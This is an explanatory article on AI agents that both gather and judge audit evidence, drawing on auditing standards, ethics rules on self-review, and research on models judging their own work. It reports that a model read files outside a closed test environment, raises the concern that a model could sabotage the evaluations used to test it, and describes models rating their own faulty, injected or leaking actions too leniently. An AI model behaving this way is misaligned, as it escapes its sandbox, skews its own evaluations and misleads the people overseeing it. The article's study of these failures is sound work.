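# AI systems as auditors: when the system that gathers the evidence also judges it

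## What an audit is and how an AI system carries one out

An audit is an examination of a claim by someone who did not make it, for people who will rely on it. The most familiar kind is the yearly audit of a company's accounts. The directors prepare the accounts, an outside accountant checks them against the records and other evidence, and investors and lenders read the accountant's opinion before they trust the figures. Auditors also examine sustainability reports and computer systems, and AI companies now speak of auditing their models.

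People have always carried out audits, in recent decades with the help of software. AI systems built on large language models, which are programs that have learned from large amounts of text to read, write and follow instructions, can now do much of this work themselves. Given a claim and access to the records, such a system looks for evidence, reads it, and reports whether the claim holds and whether the evidence is enough to support that conclusion. When it decides whether the evidence is enough, it is also judging its own search. Human auditors face the same problem and call it a self-review threat, the danger that people will not properly evaluate their own earlier work when they rely on it.

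### The parts of an audit

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes the international auditing standards, treats an audit as a kind of assurance engagement. Its *2009 Auditing Handbook A005 Glossary* (2009) describes this as work in which a practitioner evaluates some subject matter against criteria and expresses a conclusion, so that the intended users can have more confidence in the result. *The five elements*, a guide from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), lists three parties to an engagement: the practitioner, the party responsible for the information, and the users of the report. At least one user has to be someone other than the responsible party, so a company that checks its payments purely for its own information has not had an audit in this sense.

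Suppose a company made 10,000 purchase payments last year, and its management claims that they were properly approved. An AI agent has to judge whether the claim is true. The criteria are the company's own rules, which say that a manager who has authority for the amount and did not order the goods must approve each payment before the money leaves the account. The evidence is in the payment ledger, the approval system, the invoices, the e-mails and the list of who may approve how much. The reader is the company's audit committee, or an outside auditor who wants to know how far to trust the company's controls.

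A payment that breaks the rules is a deviation. Most auditors would expect some deviations among 10,000 payments, so they set a tolerable deviation rate in advance, which is the highest share of deviations at which they would still accept the claim. Their conclusion covers only whether payments were properly approved, not whether the price was fair or the goods arrived. Similarly, an auditor's opinion on a company's accounts gives no assurance that the company will survive or that its managers run it well.

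### How sure an auditor has to be

The basic definitions are in International Standard on Auditing (ISA) 200. The most recent edition used here is *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 200* (2026), issued by Ireland's audit supervisor, IAASA. Its key definitions match those in the older international text, *International Standard on Auditing 200*, from the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC).

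An auditor must obtain reasonable assurance, which IAASA defines as a high but not absolute level of assurance that the accounts contain no material misstatement. A misstatement is a difference between what the accounts report and what the accounting rules require, and it is material if it could reasonably influence the decisions of people who use the accounts. The assurance cannot be absolute because most audit evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. If an auditor cannot reach reasonable assurance, and a qualified opinion would not tell readers enough, the auditor must decline to give an opinion or withdraw. An AI agent also needs to be able to decline, because if its operator allows only "approved" or "not approved", it will return one of them even when the evidence supports neither.

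Audit risk is the risk that the auditor gives an inappropriate opinion when the accounts are in fact materially misstated. It has two components. One is the risk that the accounts contained a material misstatement before the auditor arrived, and the other is detection risk, the risk that the auditor's work fails to find it. Some auditors put the relationship into a formula, usually a simple product:

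audit risk = risk of material misstatement × detection risk

The first factor has two parts. Inherent risk is how prone an item is to error or fraud before any checks are applied, and control risk is the chance that the company's own checks fail to prevent the error or catch it in time. The approval rule for payments is one of those checks, so the agent's answer bears on control risk as well as on the payments themselves.

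Suppose the auditor aims for an audit risk of 5 percent and puts inherent risk at 50 percent. The agent reports that the approval rule works, so the auditor sets control risk at 40 percent. The risk of material misstatement is then 20 percent, and the auditor can accept a detection risk of 25 percent in the remaining tests. If the rule actually stopped nothing, control risk was 100 percent and the risk of misstatement was 50 percent, so the remaining tests should have had a detection risk of 10 percent. With the lighter tests, the actual audit risk is 12.5 percent, two and a half times the target. Real audits seldom allow such exact figures, and IAASA treats the assessment of risk as a matter of professional judgment rather than precise measurement, but relying on a control that doesn't work raises audit risk whatever the exact figures are.

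Audit risk does not include the risk of concluding that sound accounts are misstated, because auditors regard that risk as ordinarily insignificant. A company that is falsely accused will usually produce documents that refute the accusation. False alarms may deserve more attention when an AI agent flags hundreds of payments in an afternoon, since somebody has to clear each one.

Sufficiency measures the quantity of evidence. An auditor needs more evidence when the assessed risk is higher, and less when the evidence is of better quality. Appropriateness measures that quality, meaning the evidence's relevance to the claim and its reliability. More evidence may not make up for poor evidence. If purchasing clerks can edit the approver's name in the approval system, all 10,000 entries share the same weakness, and reading every one gives an agent hardly more assurance than reading fifty. Evidence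 also includes information that contradicts management's claim, and sometimes the absence of information, such as a refusal to confirm something in writing.

Auditors must exercise professional skepticism throughout this work, which means keeping a questioning mind, staying alert to signs of error or fraud, and assessing the evidence critically. IAASA gives the example of a material figure that rests on a single document of a type that is easy to forge, in a company where there is already reason to suspect fraud. Even if an auditor believes from long experience that the managers are honest, the auditor must not accept weaker evidence because of that belief.

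It is unclear what it would mean for a language model to have a skeptical attitude, but we can observe whether it follows up a contradiction or asks for a second source, so an AI system can carry out that part of skepticism. It does not take on the auditor's responsibility. The standard defines an auditor as a person, a team or a firm, and professional judgment draws on the auditor's training, knowledge and experience. An AI agent that examines payments is therefore a tool used by whoever signs the report.

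### What the agent does, step by step

An agent here is a language model run in a loop with tools. A surrounding program gives the model a task and a list of requests it can make, such as a database query or a document search. When the model writes a request, the program runs it and adds the result to the model's context, the text the model reads before writing its next request. The loop ends when the model writes a final answer or reaches a limit on time or cost. The context has a maximum size, so in a long search the agent has to replace documents with its own notes.

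The agent in this loop has two roles. As gatherer it searches for and collects the evidence. As judge it decides whether the evidence supports the claim and is enough. The roles alternate from the beginning:

1. Plan. The agent turns the claim into something it can look up. It may take "proper approval" to mean an entry in the approval system for every payment. With this it has already judged what will count as evidence, and it is unlikely to come across anything that the plan leaves out.
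2. Search or query. It writes a query that matches payments to approvals, and then has to judge whether the result answers the question. An empty result can mean that there is nothing to find or that the query was wrong.
3. Read. It opens invoices and e-mails for the payments without a match. It chooses which to open and how far to read, and decides whether each one bears on the claim and deserves belief.
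4. Summarize. It writes notes and may drop the originals from its context. Whatever it judged unimportant is then no longer in front of it.
5. Decide whether to continue. It compares what it has with what it thinks it needs. This is a judgment of sufficiency, about a body of evidence that the agent itself selected and condensed.
6. Conclude. It gives a verdict and describes its work. Many readers will see nothing else, so the agent also decides how much they learn about the gaps in its search.

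Australia's Auditing and Assurance Standards Board warns in *Impact of AI on Auditors* (2025) that AI summaries of documents may be inaccurate, leave out important aspects or use information out of context. An omission is more serious in the loop than in a single summary that a person reads next to the original, because the agent relies on its own summaries to decide whether to continue.

An example with invented figures shows how an error can pass through every step. The agent's query finds an approval for 9,640 of 10,000 payments. For the other 360, the agent finds e-mails in which an authorized manager agreed to 352 before payment, so it reports eight deviations, a rate of 0.08 percent. But the query counted any entry with the status "approved" and never compared the approval date with the payment date. If 300 of those approvals came after payment, the company had at least 308 deviations,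 or 3.08 percent. The work still looks thorough, and it covers every payment, where a human auditor would probably have tested a sample. When the agent judges whether it has enough evidence, it looks at the 9,640 matches and 352 e-mails, and nothing in them shows that the dates were never compared.

Checking every payment removes the risk that a sample misses the bad ones, but an audit can still fail to detect them in other ways. According to IAASA, the auditor may select the wrong procedure, misapply the right one, or misinterpret the result. The agent in the example misapplied a reasonable procedure and then misread the result. Remedies for human teams include planning, suitable staff, skepticism, and supervision and review of the work. An agent working alone has no second party to supervise or review it.

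A second party also needs a record of the work to review. Auditors must document their work well enough for an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit to understand the significant judgments. The equivalent for an agent is a record of its queries and of what it opened and set aside. The final answer alone would not have revealed the missing dates.

### Where AI auditors are in use

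Audit firms already use AI for parts of this loop. *Outcomes and Next Steps Technology Quality Management Roundtables* (IAASB, 2026) reports on eight roundtables that the IAASB held in the second half of 2025 with more than 240 auditors, regulators, investors and others. According to the report, firms are developing tools that look for anomalies, test transactions in detail and check that the figures in a set of accounts agree with one another and with their sources. Participants expected a move to agentic AI (systems that pursue a goal with limited supervision), which would eventually run whole audits, but they regarded human oversight as non-negotiable even then.

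Regulators describe similar uses. A 2026 report from the International Forum of Independent Audit Regulators, summarized in Acts Online's *IFIAR* (2026), covers the use of AI and other technology to assess risks and spot unusual or unauthorized transactions. The report also warns about auditors accepting a tool's output without enough skepticism. IFIAR (2026) cautions that its observations are not a comprehensive assessment of the tools or how well they work.

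Data on how common this is are weak. IT Brief New Zealand's *Audit firms embed AI while tightening validation controls* (2026) reported on a survey of more than 1,000 audit and accounting professionals, 66 percent of whom said that AI was part of their firm's strategy, in wide use in selected functions, or in pilot projects. Caseware, a software company, sponsored the survey, and the 66 percent figure combines firms that rely on AI every day with firms that only plan to use it. It also does not show how many firms let a system judge evidence it gathered itself.

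In a related use, AI companies have one model audit another, for example to test the claim that a new model does not deceive its users. A gatherer model runs many test conversations with the new one, and a judge model reads and scores the transcripts. The gatherer and judge may be copies of the same model, and the company that built the new model may also have built them. Financial auditors work from long-settled standards, but the IAASB is at an early stage in addressing assurance of AI systems. In June 2026 it discussed adding "AI and cybersecurity assurance" to the catalog of technology matters it monitors, according to IAASB's *Latest On Our Projects* (2026).

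### The draft standards of August 2026

The rules on audit evidence are being revised. On August 5, 2026, the board released drafts of three standards (IAASB, 2026): ISA 330, on how auditors respond to the risks they have assessed; ISA 500, on audit evidence; and ISA 520, on analytical procedures, in which auditors compare figures with the values they expect. The drafts are open for comment until December 15, 2026. IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) schedules the final versions for the fourth quarter of 2027. The board proposes at least 18 months between approval and effect, so on the current plan the new rules would apply to accounting periods beginning around mid-2029 or later.

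None of the three drafts contains separate requirements for AI. The board concluded that rules tied to particular technologies would become outdated too quickly, and put its guidance on technological tools in an appendix. An early 2026 version of that appendix, reproduced in AUASB (2026), left the auditor's responsibilities the same whether the auditor works by hand, with tools or with both. In 2023 the Australian board had listed the lack of a technology focus as one of its main reservations about an earlier draft of ISA 500. The appendix partly addresses that concern, but it adds no new duty for a firm that hands the whole loop to an agent.

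Two of the proposed changes affect the payments case. AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) explains that under the draft of ISA 500, information becomes audit evidence only after the auditor has applied audit procedures to it. The auditor would also have to evaluate the information's relevance and reliability, whereas the present standard only requires the auditor to consider them. The draft lists attributes of reliability such as accuracy and authenticity. On this view, the results of an agent's query become evidence only after someone has checked them, and it is doubtful that the agent's own reading of them counts as that check.

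The other change is in ISA 330. Auditors must currently test the figures directly for every material class of transactions, however low they judge the risk. The board proposes to drop that requirement and to let auditors rely on tests of controls alone where the risk is not at the higher end. The agent's examination of payment approvals is a test of a control. Under the proposal, a mistake by the agent would be more likely to go undetected, because there might be no later test of the payments. The Australian board's staff called dropping the requirement potentially problematic, because risk assessments may be imperfect and controls can fail. They noted that the American standards still require direct tests of material items even at low risk.

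Guidance on AI will arrive sooner than the standards. The IAASB is preparing four non-binding guides on how audit firms should manage the quality of AI-enabled tools, and it aims to approve the full series by June 2027. *International News* (2026), from Singapore's accountancy institute ISCA, reported that the IAASB has already published the first.

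## When gathering and judging in one system is a self-review threat

Auditing standards cover how an auditor collects and weighs evidence. The profession's ethics code, issued by the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA), covers whether the auditor is in a position to weigh it fairly. Professional bodies in Britain, Ireland, South Africa and elsewhere base their own codes on it. IESBA did not write the code with AI agents in mind, and the code has no rule on whether one system may both gather and judge evidence, but it does contain a definition and a method that help answer that question.

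### What the code means by self-review

Self-review is one of five kinds of threat to an accountant's judgment that IESBA lists. Paragraph 120.6 A3 describes it as the danger that accountants will not appropriately evaluate the results of a previous judgment or activity when they rely on those results for a judgment in their current work. The earlier work may be their own or that of someone else in the same firm. The definition does not require dishonesty or an interest in the outcome. An accountant who sincerely wants to find errors still faces the threat, because whatever caused a mistake in the earlier work may also keep them from noticing it later.

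ISCA's *Case Study 1* gives a typical example. An accountant audits about ten companies whose bookkeeper is an advisory firm the accountant owns. If the firm's staff recorded an expense wrongly, the accountant has to find a mistake made by their own business. IRBA's *Final Pronouncement* (2023), the South African audit regulator's version of recent changes to the code, gives another example, in which an auditor installs a client's financial system and then reports on whether it works.

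Accountants have to identify such threats, evaluate whether each is at an acceptable level, and address any that are not. To evaluate a threat, they consider what a reasonable and informed third party would conclude, meaning an impartial person who weighs the same facts and knows enough to understand them. To address it, they can remove the circumstances that create it, apply safeguards that reduce it, or decline the work. If the facts change, they have to evaluate the threat again.

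How strict the rules are depends on the client. For a small private company, an audit firm may do routine bookkeeping if, for example, it uses staff from outside the audit team or has an uninvolved reviewer check the work. For a public interest entity, such as a listed company, the firm must not provide any service that might create a self-review threat to the audit, whatever safeguards it uses.

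### Three situations to keep apart

People say an AI system "checks its own work" in at least three situations, and the definition fits some better than others.

An agent may judge whether its own search was enough. In the payments case, that decision relied on smaller ones the agent had already made, such as what to count as an approval. All these decisions were part of one continuous task, so it is debatable whether the earlier ones are "previous" judgments in the code's sense. The practical difficulty is clearer, because IESBA tells accountants to consider whether relevant information might be missing, and the agent has to judge this from the material its own search returned.

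An agent may also review its own conclusion. Suppose it has reported eight deviations and its operator asks it to double-check. This is much closer to what the code describes, because the agent now has a finished judgment to evaluate. IESBA warns of anchoring on initial information, favoring evidence that confirms a belief, and overconfidence. Its list is about people, and only experiments can show how far models have similar tendencies. But the review can fail even without them. If the agent still takes the status "approved" as proof of approval before payment, it will run a similar query and find the same eight deviations.

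The definition fits best when the system audits something that it, a copy of it or its maker produced. If the company had used the same model to read each invoice and enter the approvals, the agent would be evaluating the model's own decisions. The code's wording about colleagues in the same firm extends naturally to copies, and there is more reason to apply it to them because they have the same learned parameters, whereas two accountants differ in training and experience. A maker that audits its own model also has a self-interest threat, because it wants to release the model.

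### A model that helped to debug its own tests

AI companies release a major model with a system card, a long document that describes how they tested it. In the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic disclosed that it had used the model extensively to debug the software that evaluated it, analyze results and fix problems under time pressure. Anthropic used the model for this work through Claude Code, its tool for having a model read, change and run code.

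Evaluation software gives a model tasks, records what it does and computes a score. A model that debugs the software used to evaluate it may have to decide whether a failed task shows a weakness in the model or a fault in the test. If the model wrongly judges a valid test faulty and removes it, the model's score rises and the results look cleaner.

Anthropic's stated concern was sabotage, since a misaligned model (one with goals its developers did not intend) could influence the tests used to measure it. The company did not consider this a significant risk for Opus 4.6 because it believes its current training methods are unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent goals of that kind, and it had found no evidence of them in this model. The second reason is partly circular if the tests for such goals ran on software the model had helped to repair, and Anthropic's disclosure does not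 specify which parts the model worked on. Neither reason addresses honest mistakes. A model with no hidden goals can still misread a test, and Anthropic warned that teams in a hurry may accept code changes they do not fully understand.

Critics responded quickly to the disclosure. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that Anthropic acknowledged the circularity without resolving it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Peter Wildeford, who credited Anthropic for publishing so much detail but called for independent evaluators "with real authority".

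People also did some of the judging. Specialist teams at Anthropic summarized the results on dangerous capabilities, a separate internal team reviewed and criticized their report, and the chief executive and the officer responsible for the company's safety policy made the final decision. All of them work for the company that built the model. METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, then reviewed Anthropic's separate report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

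In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the main conclusion, that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible, and that Anthropic's assessment had found no evidence of dangerous goals. The weight of that finding depends on the claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment, and METR was uncertain about that claim. METR also noted that another Claude model had done much of the grading in one group of tests. Anthropic told METR privately that one of its experiments had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability to carry out hidden tasks, which made METR slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered problems in the other experiments. METR said it would have been less confident overall if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

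Anthropic has since gone further in using its models as reviewers. Its *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Anthropic asked an instance of the earlier Claude Mythos 5 to review the company's assessment of the new model's behavior, and gave the instance access to many internal discussion channels. Anthropic called this an experimental source of additional assurance. The card also reports that outside evaluators, rather than the company's own evaluations, caught several recent incidents. In one, a testing partner noticed that Fable 5.1 was reading files outside the closed test environment. The partner investigated and found that the older Fable 5 had used the same loophole.

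### The objection from human practice

Human auditors routinely gather evidence and decide whether it is enough, so they could reasonably ask why an AI system doing both is a concern. An auditor who pulls fifty invoices from a file also decides whether to pull fifty more, and no standard requires someone uninvolved in the search to make that decision. Handing it to such a person would often be a bad idea, because the auditor who did the search knows which documents were hard to get and which explanations sounded unconvincing.

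The code's text supports this view. In its rules on services to audit clients, IESBA uses a narrower definition in which the earlier judgment or activity has to come from a non-assurance service, such as bookkeeping or installing software. According to IRBA's text, before a firm takes on such a service, it has to consider whether the results will affect the client's records, internal controls or accounts, and whether the audit team will later evaluate or rely on the firm's work. Searching the payment ledger does not change it, so the search would not meet the first condition. The general definition is broader but also separates a previous activity from a current one, whereas gathering and evaluating evidence are usually parts of the same audit.

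The objection is right that the rules do not forbid an auditor from gathering and judging the same evidence, so an AI agent does not breach the code merely by doing both. When an agent judges the results of its own search, the term "self-review threat" applies only by analogy with the code.

The objection is weaker when an agent reviews its own conclusion, because the profession recognizes self-review threats within a single audit. *Objectivity of Engagement Quality Reviewer and Other Appropriate Reviewers*, an addition to the ethics code, identifies such a threat when a partner who led an audit becomes its quality reviewer. The partner must wait at least two years before taking the role. The objection does not apply to a system that audits its own product, since human auditors are also restricted from doing that.

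### What surrounds a human auditor

The rules let human auditors judge evidence they gathered themselves, but other people also look at that evidence, and the auditor faces consequences for mistakes. According to IESBA, training requirements, complaint systems, monitoring by regulators and disciplinary procedures all affect how serious a threat is.

In a large audit, junior staff collect most of the evidence, a manager reviews their work as it proceeds, and a partner takes responsibility for the conclusion, so human teams already separate gathering from judging to some extent. An agent has no manager unless its operator provides one, which is not easy. IAASB's *Technology Quality Management Roundtables Feedback* (2026) reports that participants named the direction, supervision and review of work done with AI tools as a practical challenge. Some firms have responded by certifying tools in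 tiers, testing them repeatedly and setting up procedures to escalate anomalies. The board's own guide to overseeing AI tools during an audit is due in April or May 2027, according to IAASB's *Technology and the Future of Audit and Assurance*.

In an engagement quality review, someone outside the audit team evaluates the team's significant judgments and conclusions before the auditor signs the report. The reviewer reads selected parts of the file and questions the team but does not repeat the audit. These reviews have their own standard, ISQM 2, which IAASB (2025) amended for audits of periods that begin on or after December 15, 2026. An operator can arrange a similar review of an AI agent's work by a person or another system. How much the review adds depends on how different the reviewer is from the agent and on what the reviewer gets to see.

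Liability is harder to reproduce in an AI system, which has no license or savings to lose. Human auditors who sign a careless opinion can face lawsuits, fines and the loss of their license, which gives them a reason to do one more test when they feel unsure. IESBA (2026) stressed in July that accountants remain responsible for their judgments whatever the level of automation. The person who signs therefore has a strong reason to check the agent's work, but this helps only as far as that person can check it.

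Inspection comes last, when a regulator reviews the file of a finished audit. An AI system could leave a better record for this than people do, because it can log every query and every document it opens with little extra work, while human auditors write up their work afterwards and selectively. This helps only if the operator keeps the record and the regulator can read it.

So an AI system lacks personal liability altogether, and it lacks the other three by default. These arrangements also fail for human auditors, so it would be unfair to compare an agent with an ideal audit team. Two further differences still justify more caution with an agent. First, a fault in a widely used model can affect every audit that relies on it, whereas a single accountant's blind spot affects only that accountant's clients. Second, separating the two jobs is cheaper with AI. The expense of another experienced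 partner is a good reason to let one person do both, but a second AI session is cheap, so that reason is weaker for an agent. The new judge will, however, lose some of what the gatherer learned during the search.

IESBA's *Emerging Technologies* (2026), published by the board's staff in July, helps to explain why ordinary supervision may not be enough. It lists characteristics of new technology that can create or worsen ethical threats. ICAEW's *Seven ways technology can challenge ethics* (2026) gives these as opacity, varying outputs from the same input, dependence on data, continual adaptation, autonomy, scalability and speed. Opacity makes built-in assumptions harder to spot, and speed leaves less time for a person to intervene. The IESBA publication is guidance and does not change the code, and ICAS's *IESBA issues snapshot on the ethical implications of using technology, including AI*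 reports that the board has decided against further changes for now. The board's next publication on technology is expected to deal with AI specifically.

### When an audit firm relies on a tool it built

An audit firm that develops its own AI agent fits the code's wording much more closely. IESBA's *Final Pronouncement* (2023) revised the code to address technology, with most changes in effect since December 15, 2024. The South African text of those revisions illustrates a technology-related self-review threat with a tool that the auditor or the firm designed or developed using its own knowledge, expertise or judgment.

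In the payments case, suppose the firm's specialists built the agent and decided that an entry marked "approved" counts as proper approval. When an audit team at the same firm relies on the agent's report months later, it is also relying on a colleague's earlier judgment, probably without knowing that anyone made one. The team also has reasons to trust the tool that are unrelated to evidence, because the firm paid for it and their colleagues are proud of it.

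The code does not ban such tools, but auditors must determine whether the output of any technology is appropriate for the purpose before they use it. Under IRBA's text, they should consider whether anyone has properly tested the tool, whether they or an expert they can consult can explain how it works, and whether its inputs are suitable. They should also consider whether their position in the firm lets them get this information, since junior members of an audit team often can't. Assessment by a third party can lower the threat. Buying a tool from an outside vendor means the firm did not write it, but ICAEW's account of the July publication mentions suppliers that update their software without being fully open about the changes.

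CCAB, the joint committee of professional accountancy bodies in Britain and Ireland, takes a similar position in its draft *statement to the accountancy profession on the ethical use of artificial intelligence* (2026), issued for consultation in June. The draft sees a self-review threat where accountants use an AI system that they helped to design or implement "without independent oversight". Its safeguards include internal controls, third-party assessments and training. For agents, it recommends "constrained autonomy", in which the accountant sets the limits, monitors the agent and can intervene. It gives no specific advice about an agent that judges evidence it gathered itself.

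CCAB's process for producing the draft is a small example of the problem. Its ethics group gave several AI tools a first draft and a set of references, then combined the results and checked the combined text. The group was therefore checking a document based on its own draft. Technical specialists from the member bodies also checked it, and CCAB then asked the whole profession for comments.

The rules become much stricter if the firm also supplies its tool to the company it audits, because the tool may become part of the company's internal controls. The firm must not supply the tool to a public interest entity if doing so might create a self-review threat. If the tool approves payments for the company, the firm may be taking on a management responsibility, which the code forbids for every audit client.

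### Deciding when one system may do both

IESBA has no test for when one AI system may both gather and judge evidence. The procedure below adapts IESBA's three steps, and its questions require judgment to answer.

1. Ask who produced the thing under audit. If the system, a copy of it or its maker did, someone else should judge the evidence. If nobody else can, do not issue a conclusion for outsiders to rely on.
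2. Consider the stakes. Ask who will rely on the conclusion, and what they would do differently if they knew it was wrong.
3. Consider how easy the work is to check. Find the step on which the conclusion depends most, and ask whether another person could redo it from the original records without using the agent's notes.
4. Consider whether people could reverse the consequences. An error that comes to light next week may cost an afternoon, while one that comes to light after investors have acted may be beyond repair.
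5. Decide. If the stakes are low and the consequences are reversible, one system may do both jobs. If the stakes are higher, it may do both only when the decisive step is easy to check and someone has checked it before anyone relies on the result. If checking is hard or the consequences are irreversible, use a separate judge. Repeat the assessment whenever the model, its instructions or its use changes.

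Suppose the company's accounts department runs the payments agent every week to pick out entries for a clerk to look at. The agent can both gather the evidence and judge it, because a payment it misses may turn up later and nobody outside the department relies on the list.

A yearly report to the audit committee needs more care, because the committee may rely on it to conclude that the approval rule works. The decisive step, matching payments to approvals, is easy to check. A staff member can draw 100 of the 9,640 matched payments at random and compare the dates on the original records. If 300 of the matches are wrong, the chance of finding at least one is about 96 percent. The dates have to be compared because someone who only confirms that an approval exists will find nothing wrong, even in 1,000 payments. With a proper check, the agent can still both gather and judge the evidence, and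 the committee can reopen the question if something turns up later.

An outside auditor who wants to use the agent's conclusion to cut back other tests, however, should have a separate judge decide whether the evidence is enough, and give that judge access to the payment records as well as the agent's report. If the approval rule doesn't work, the lighter tests leave audit risk well above its target, and investors and lenders may have acted on the signed opinion by the time anyone notices. If the same model had entered the approvals, it should not judge them in any of these cases except the weekly screening, where a clerk makes the decision.

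## What experiments show when a model judges its own work

Since 2024, researchers have run many experiments to find out whether language models share the weakness that the ethics code guards against in people. The experiments concern three effects that are easy to confuse:

- Self-attribution bias is a model's tendency to rate an action more favorably when the conversation presents it as the model's own.
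- Self-preference is a model's tendency to favor its own answers over those of other models or people, even when nobody has told it who wrote them.
- The self-correction blind spot is a model's failure to correct an error in its own response when it would correct the same error in a user's message.

Self-attribution bias applies most directly to the payments agent, which reports eight deviations and may then have to check that conclusion in the same conversation.

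### The same action in three conversations

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) used the turns of a conversation between a user and a language model to change who appeared to have taken an action, while keeping the action the same. They compared three versions. In the same-turn version, the model did a task and rated the result in a single response. In the later-turn version, the model finished the task and the user then asked for a rating. In the fresh-context version, a new conversation began with a user message that contained the finished work and asked the model to rate it.

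The study appeared in March 2026 and covered ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The main test used software bugs that a weaker model had failed to fix, taken from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems in open-source projects. Each model wrote a patch, a code change meant to fix the bug, and rated on a ten-point scale how likely it was to be correct. The researchers then ran the project's own tests to check whether the patch worked.

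AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures the quality of the ratings as the chance that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. When GPT-5 rated its own patches in a fresh context, its AUROC was 0.99. It fell to 0.92 when GPT-5 rated them in a later turn, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in the same response. GPT-5 therefore put about 1 pair in 100 in the wrong order in a fresh context, and about 11 in 100 in the same response.

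The high score in a fresh context shows that GPT-5 could recognize most of its faulty patches. The AUROC declined because ratings of faulty patches rose more than ratings of working ones. Adding a point to every rating would not have changed the AUROC, because the patches would have stayed in the same order. Overrating faulty work is the worse error in an audit, because it makes deviations look more like proper payments.

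A second test concerned security. The researchers planted unsafe instructions in code comments that appeared to come from the project's maintainers, such as an instruction to build a database command in a way that attackers can exploit. This is a form of prompt injection, in which text in the material a model reads acts as an instruction. They kept only the patches in which the model had followed the planted comments, so every patch contained a weakness. In one setting, the model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the conversation presented it as the model's own. The test included no sound patches, so it can't show whether the model also became more likely to approve good work.

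The computer-use tasks produced some extreme reversals. In one simulation, a model with access to a company's e-mail could forward confidential documents to outsiders. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a real leak 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context but 0 when the leak was part of its own conversation. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times less common.

The researchers varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could write before answering in the security test, and the bias did not consistently decline with more reasoning. They tested this on only one model and one task. The study also left out long jobs with many turns, and its models date from 2024 and 2025, so the size of the bias in the agents that firms now use is uncertain.

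A smaller experiment on finding errors gave a weaker result. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, then asked the same model to find them. Song scored each review with F1, which combines the share of reported errors that were real with the share of real errors that the model reported. A review in a fresh session scored 28.6 percent and a single review in the original session scored 27.1 percent, a difference that chance could easily explain. A second review in the original session scored clearly lower, at 21.7 percent.

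The first version of Song's paper claimed a clear advantage for the fresh session over the single review. Song withdrew that claim after averaging the repeated runs and excluding one whose records could not be traced to the model's output. The reviews also differed in language, with the fresh sessions answering in English and the original ones in Korean. Asking for a list of errors may leave less room for leniency than asking for a rating, but neither study tested this.

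### Telling the model that it is the author

Khullar and colleagues tested whether self-attribution bias arises because the model knows the work is its own. In the fresh-context version, they told the model that it had written the patch, that another model had written it, or nothing about authorship. A given model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. The large shifts appeared only when the patch was in the model's own part of the conversation.

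*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) has since found that labels do matter. Ten models each chose 20 sentences from a list of 200 as ingredients for a story, then rated selections on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers matched selections that a judge had previously rated about equally. Calling a selection "your own selection" rather than the work of "another language model" raised its average rating by 0.43 points, whether or not the label was true. When the researchers repeated the test with research proposals, the label raised the overall rating by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but lowered the feasibility rating by about 0.1.

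These results conflict less than they seem to. A shift of 0.43 points on a scale from 1 to 7 is about 7 percent of the range, and half a point out of ten is 5 percent. Merely telling a model who wrote the work may therefore have a small effect in both studies, and a much larger one when the work appears in the model's own earlier turn. A label may also influence judgments of stories more than judgments of code safety, because judging a story is more a matter of taste.

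*Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) adds evidence from debates between models. The experiment relabeled another debater's response as the receiving model's own previous response, leaving the wording unchanged. Three models, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, moved toward the relabeled text by 0.75 to 1.30 logits (units of log odds), which multiplies the odds in favor of the text by roughly 2.1 to 3.7. Moving the text to a different place in the prompt while keeping its label had an effect about 40 times smaller. The label presents the text as the model's latest contribution to an ongoing debate, so this setup is closer to the later-turn version than to a bare statement of authorship.

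### Why tests on fixed examples miss the bias

Developers usually test a judge on a fixed set of examples, because they need to know the right answers in advance. The examples come from people, other models or old sessions. To test how a model judges its own work in a later turn, a developer inserts an example into the conversation as if the model had just written it.

Khullar and colleagues found that the bias often disappears when a model rates another model's work that has been presented as its own. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches under this false attribution, its AUROC was 0.99 in both the same-turn and later-turn versions. When GPT-5 rated the patches it had written, its AUROC was 0.89 and 0.92, respectively. Some of that gap could come from differences between the two judges. But the researchers compared many pairs of judges and authors, and ratings generally rose most when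 the judge and the author were the same model. Models seem to recognize their own work, although the study did not establish how.

Suppose a developer collects 100 faulty patches written by other models, finds that the judge rates 95 of them below 6, and decides to block everything that scores below 6. In use, the model rates its own faulty patches two points higher, so many that would have scored 4 or 5 now pass. The developer could not have predicted this from the test, which included none of the model's own patches. An audit committee would have the same problem if it tested the payments agent on matches prepared by accountants. A good result would show that the agent can spot bad matches in the accountants' work, but not that it can spot its own, which its job also requires.

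Fixed examples sometimes reveal the bias too. Khullar and colleagues also wrote 200 computer-use scenarios, half of them about phishing or other scam e-mails, and ratings of risk shifted noticeably even though the models had not taken the actions. With essays on ethical questions, however, seven of the ten models judged the essays more harmful, on average, when the conversation presented them as their own. Gemma 3 rated them 2.4 points out of ten more harmful, while Claude 3.5 Haiku was more lenient by 0.7 points. Tests on fixed examples can therefore find leniency, no effect or undue harshness, and none of these results reliably predicts how a model will judge work it has just done.

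### Self-preference

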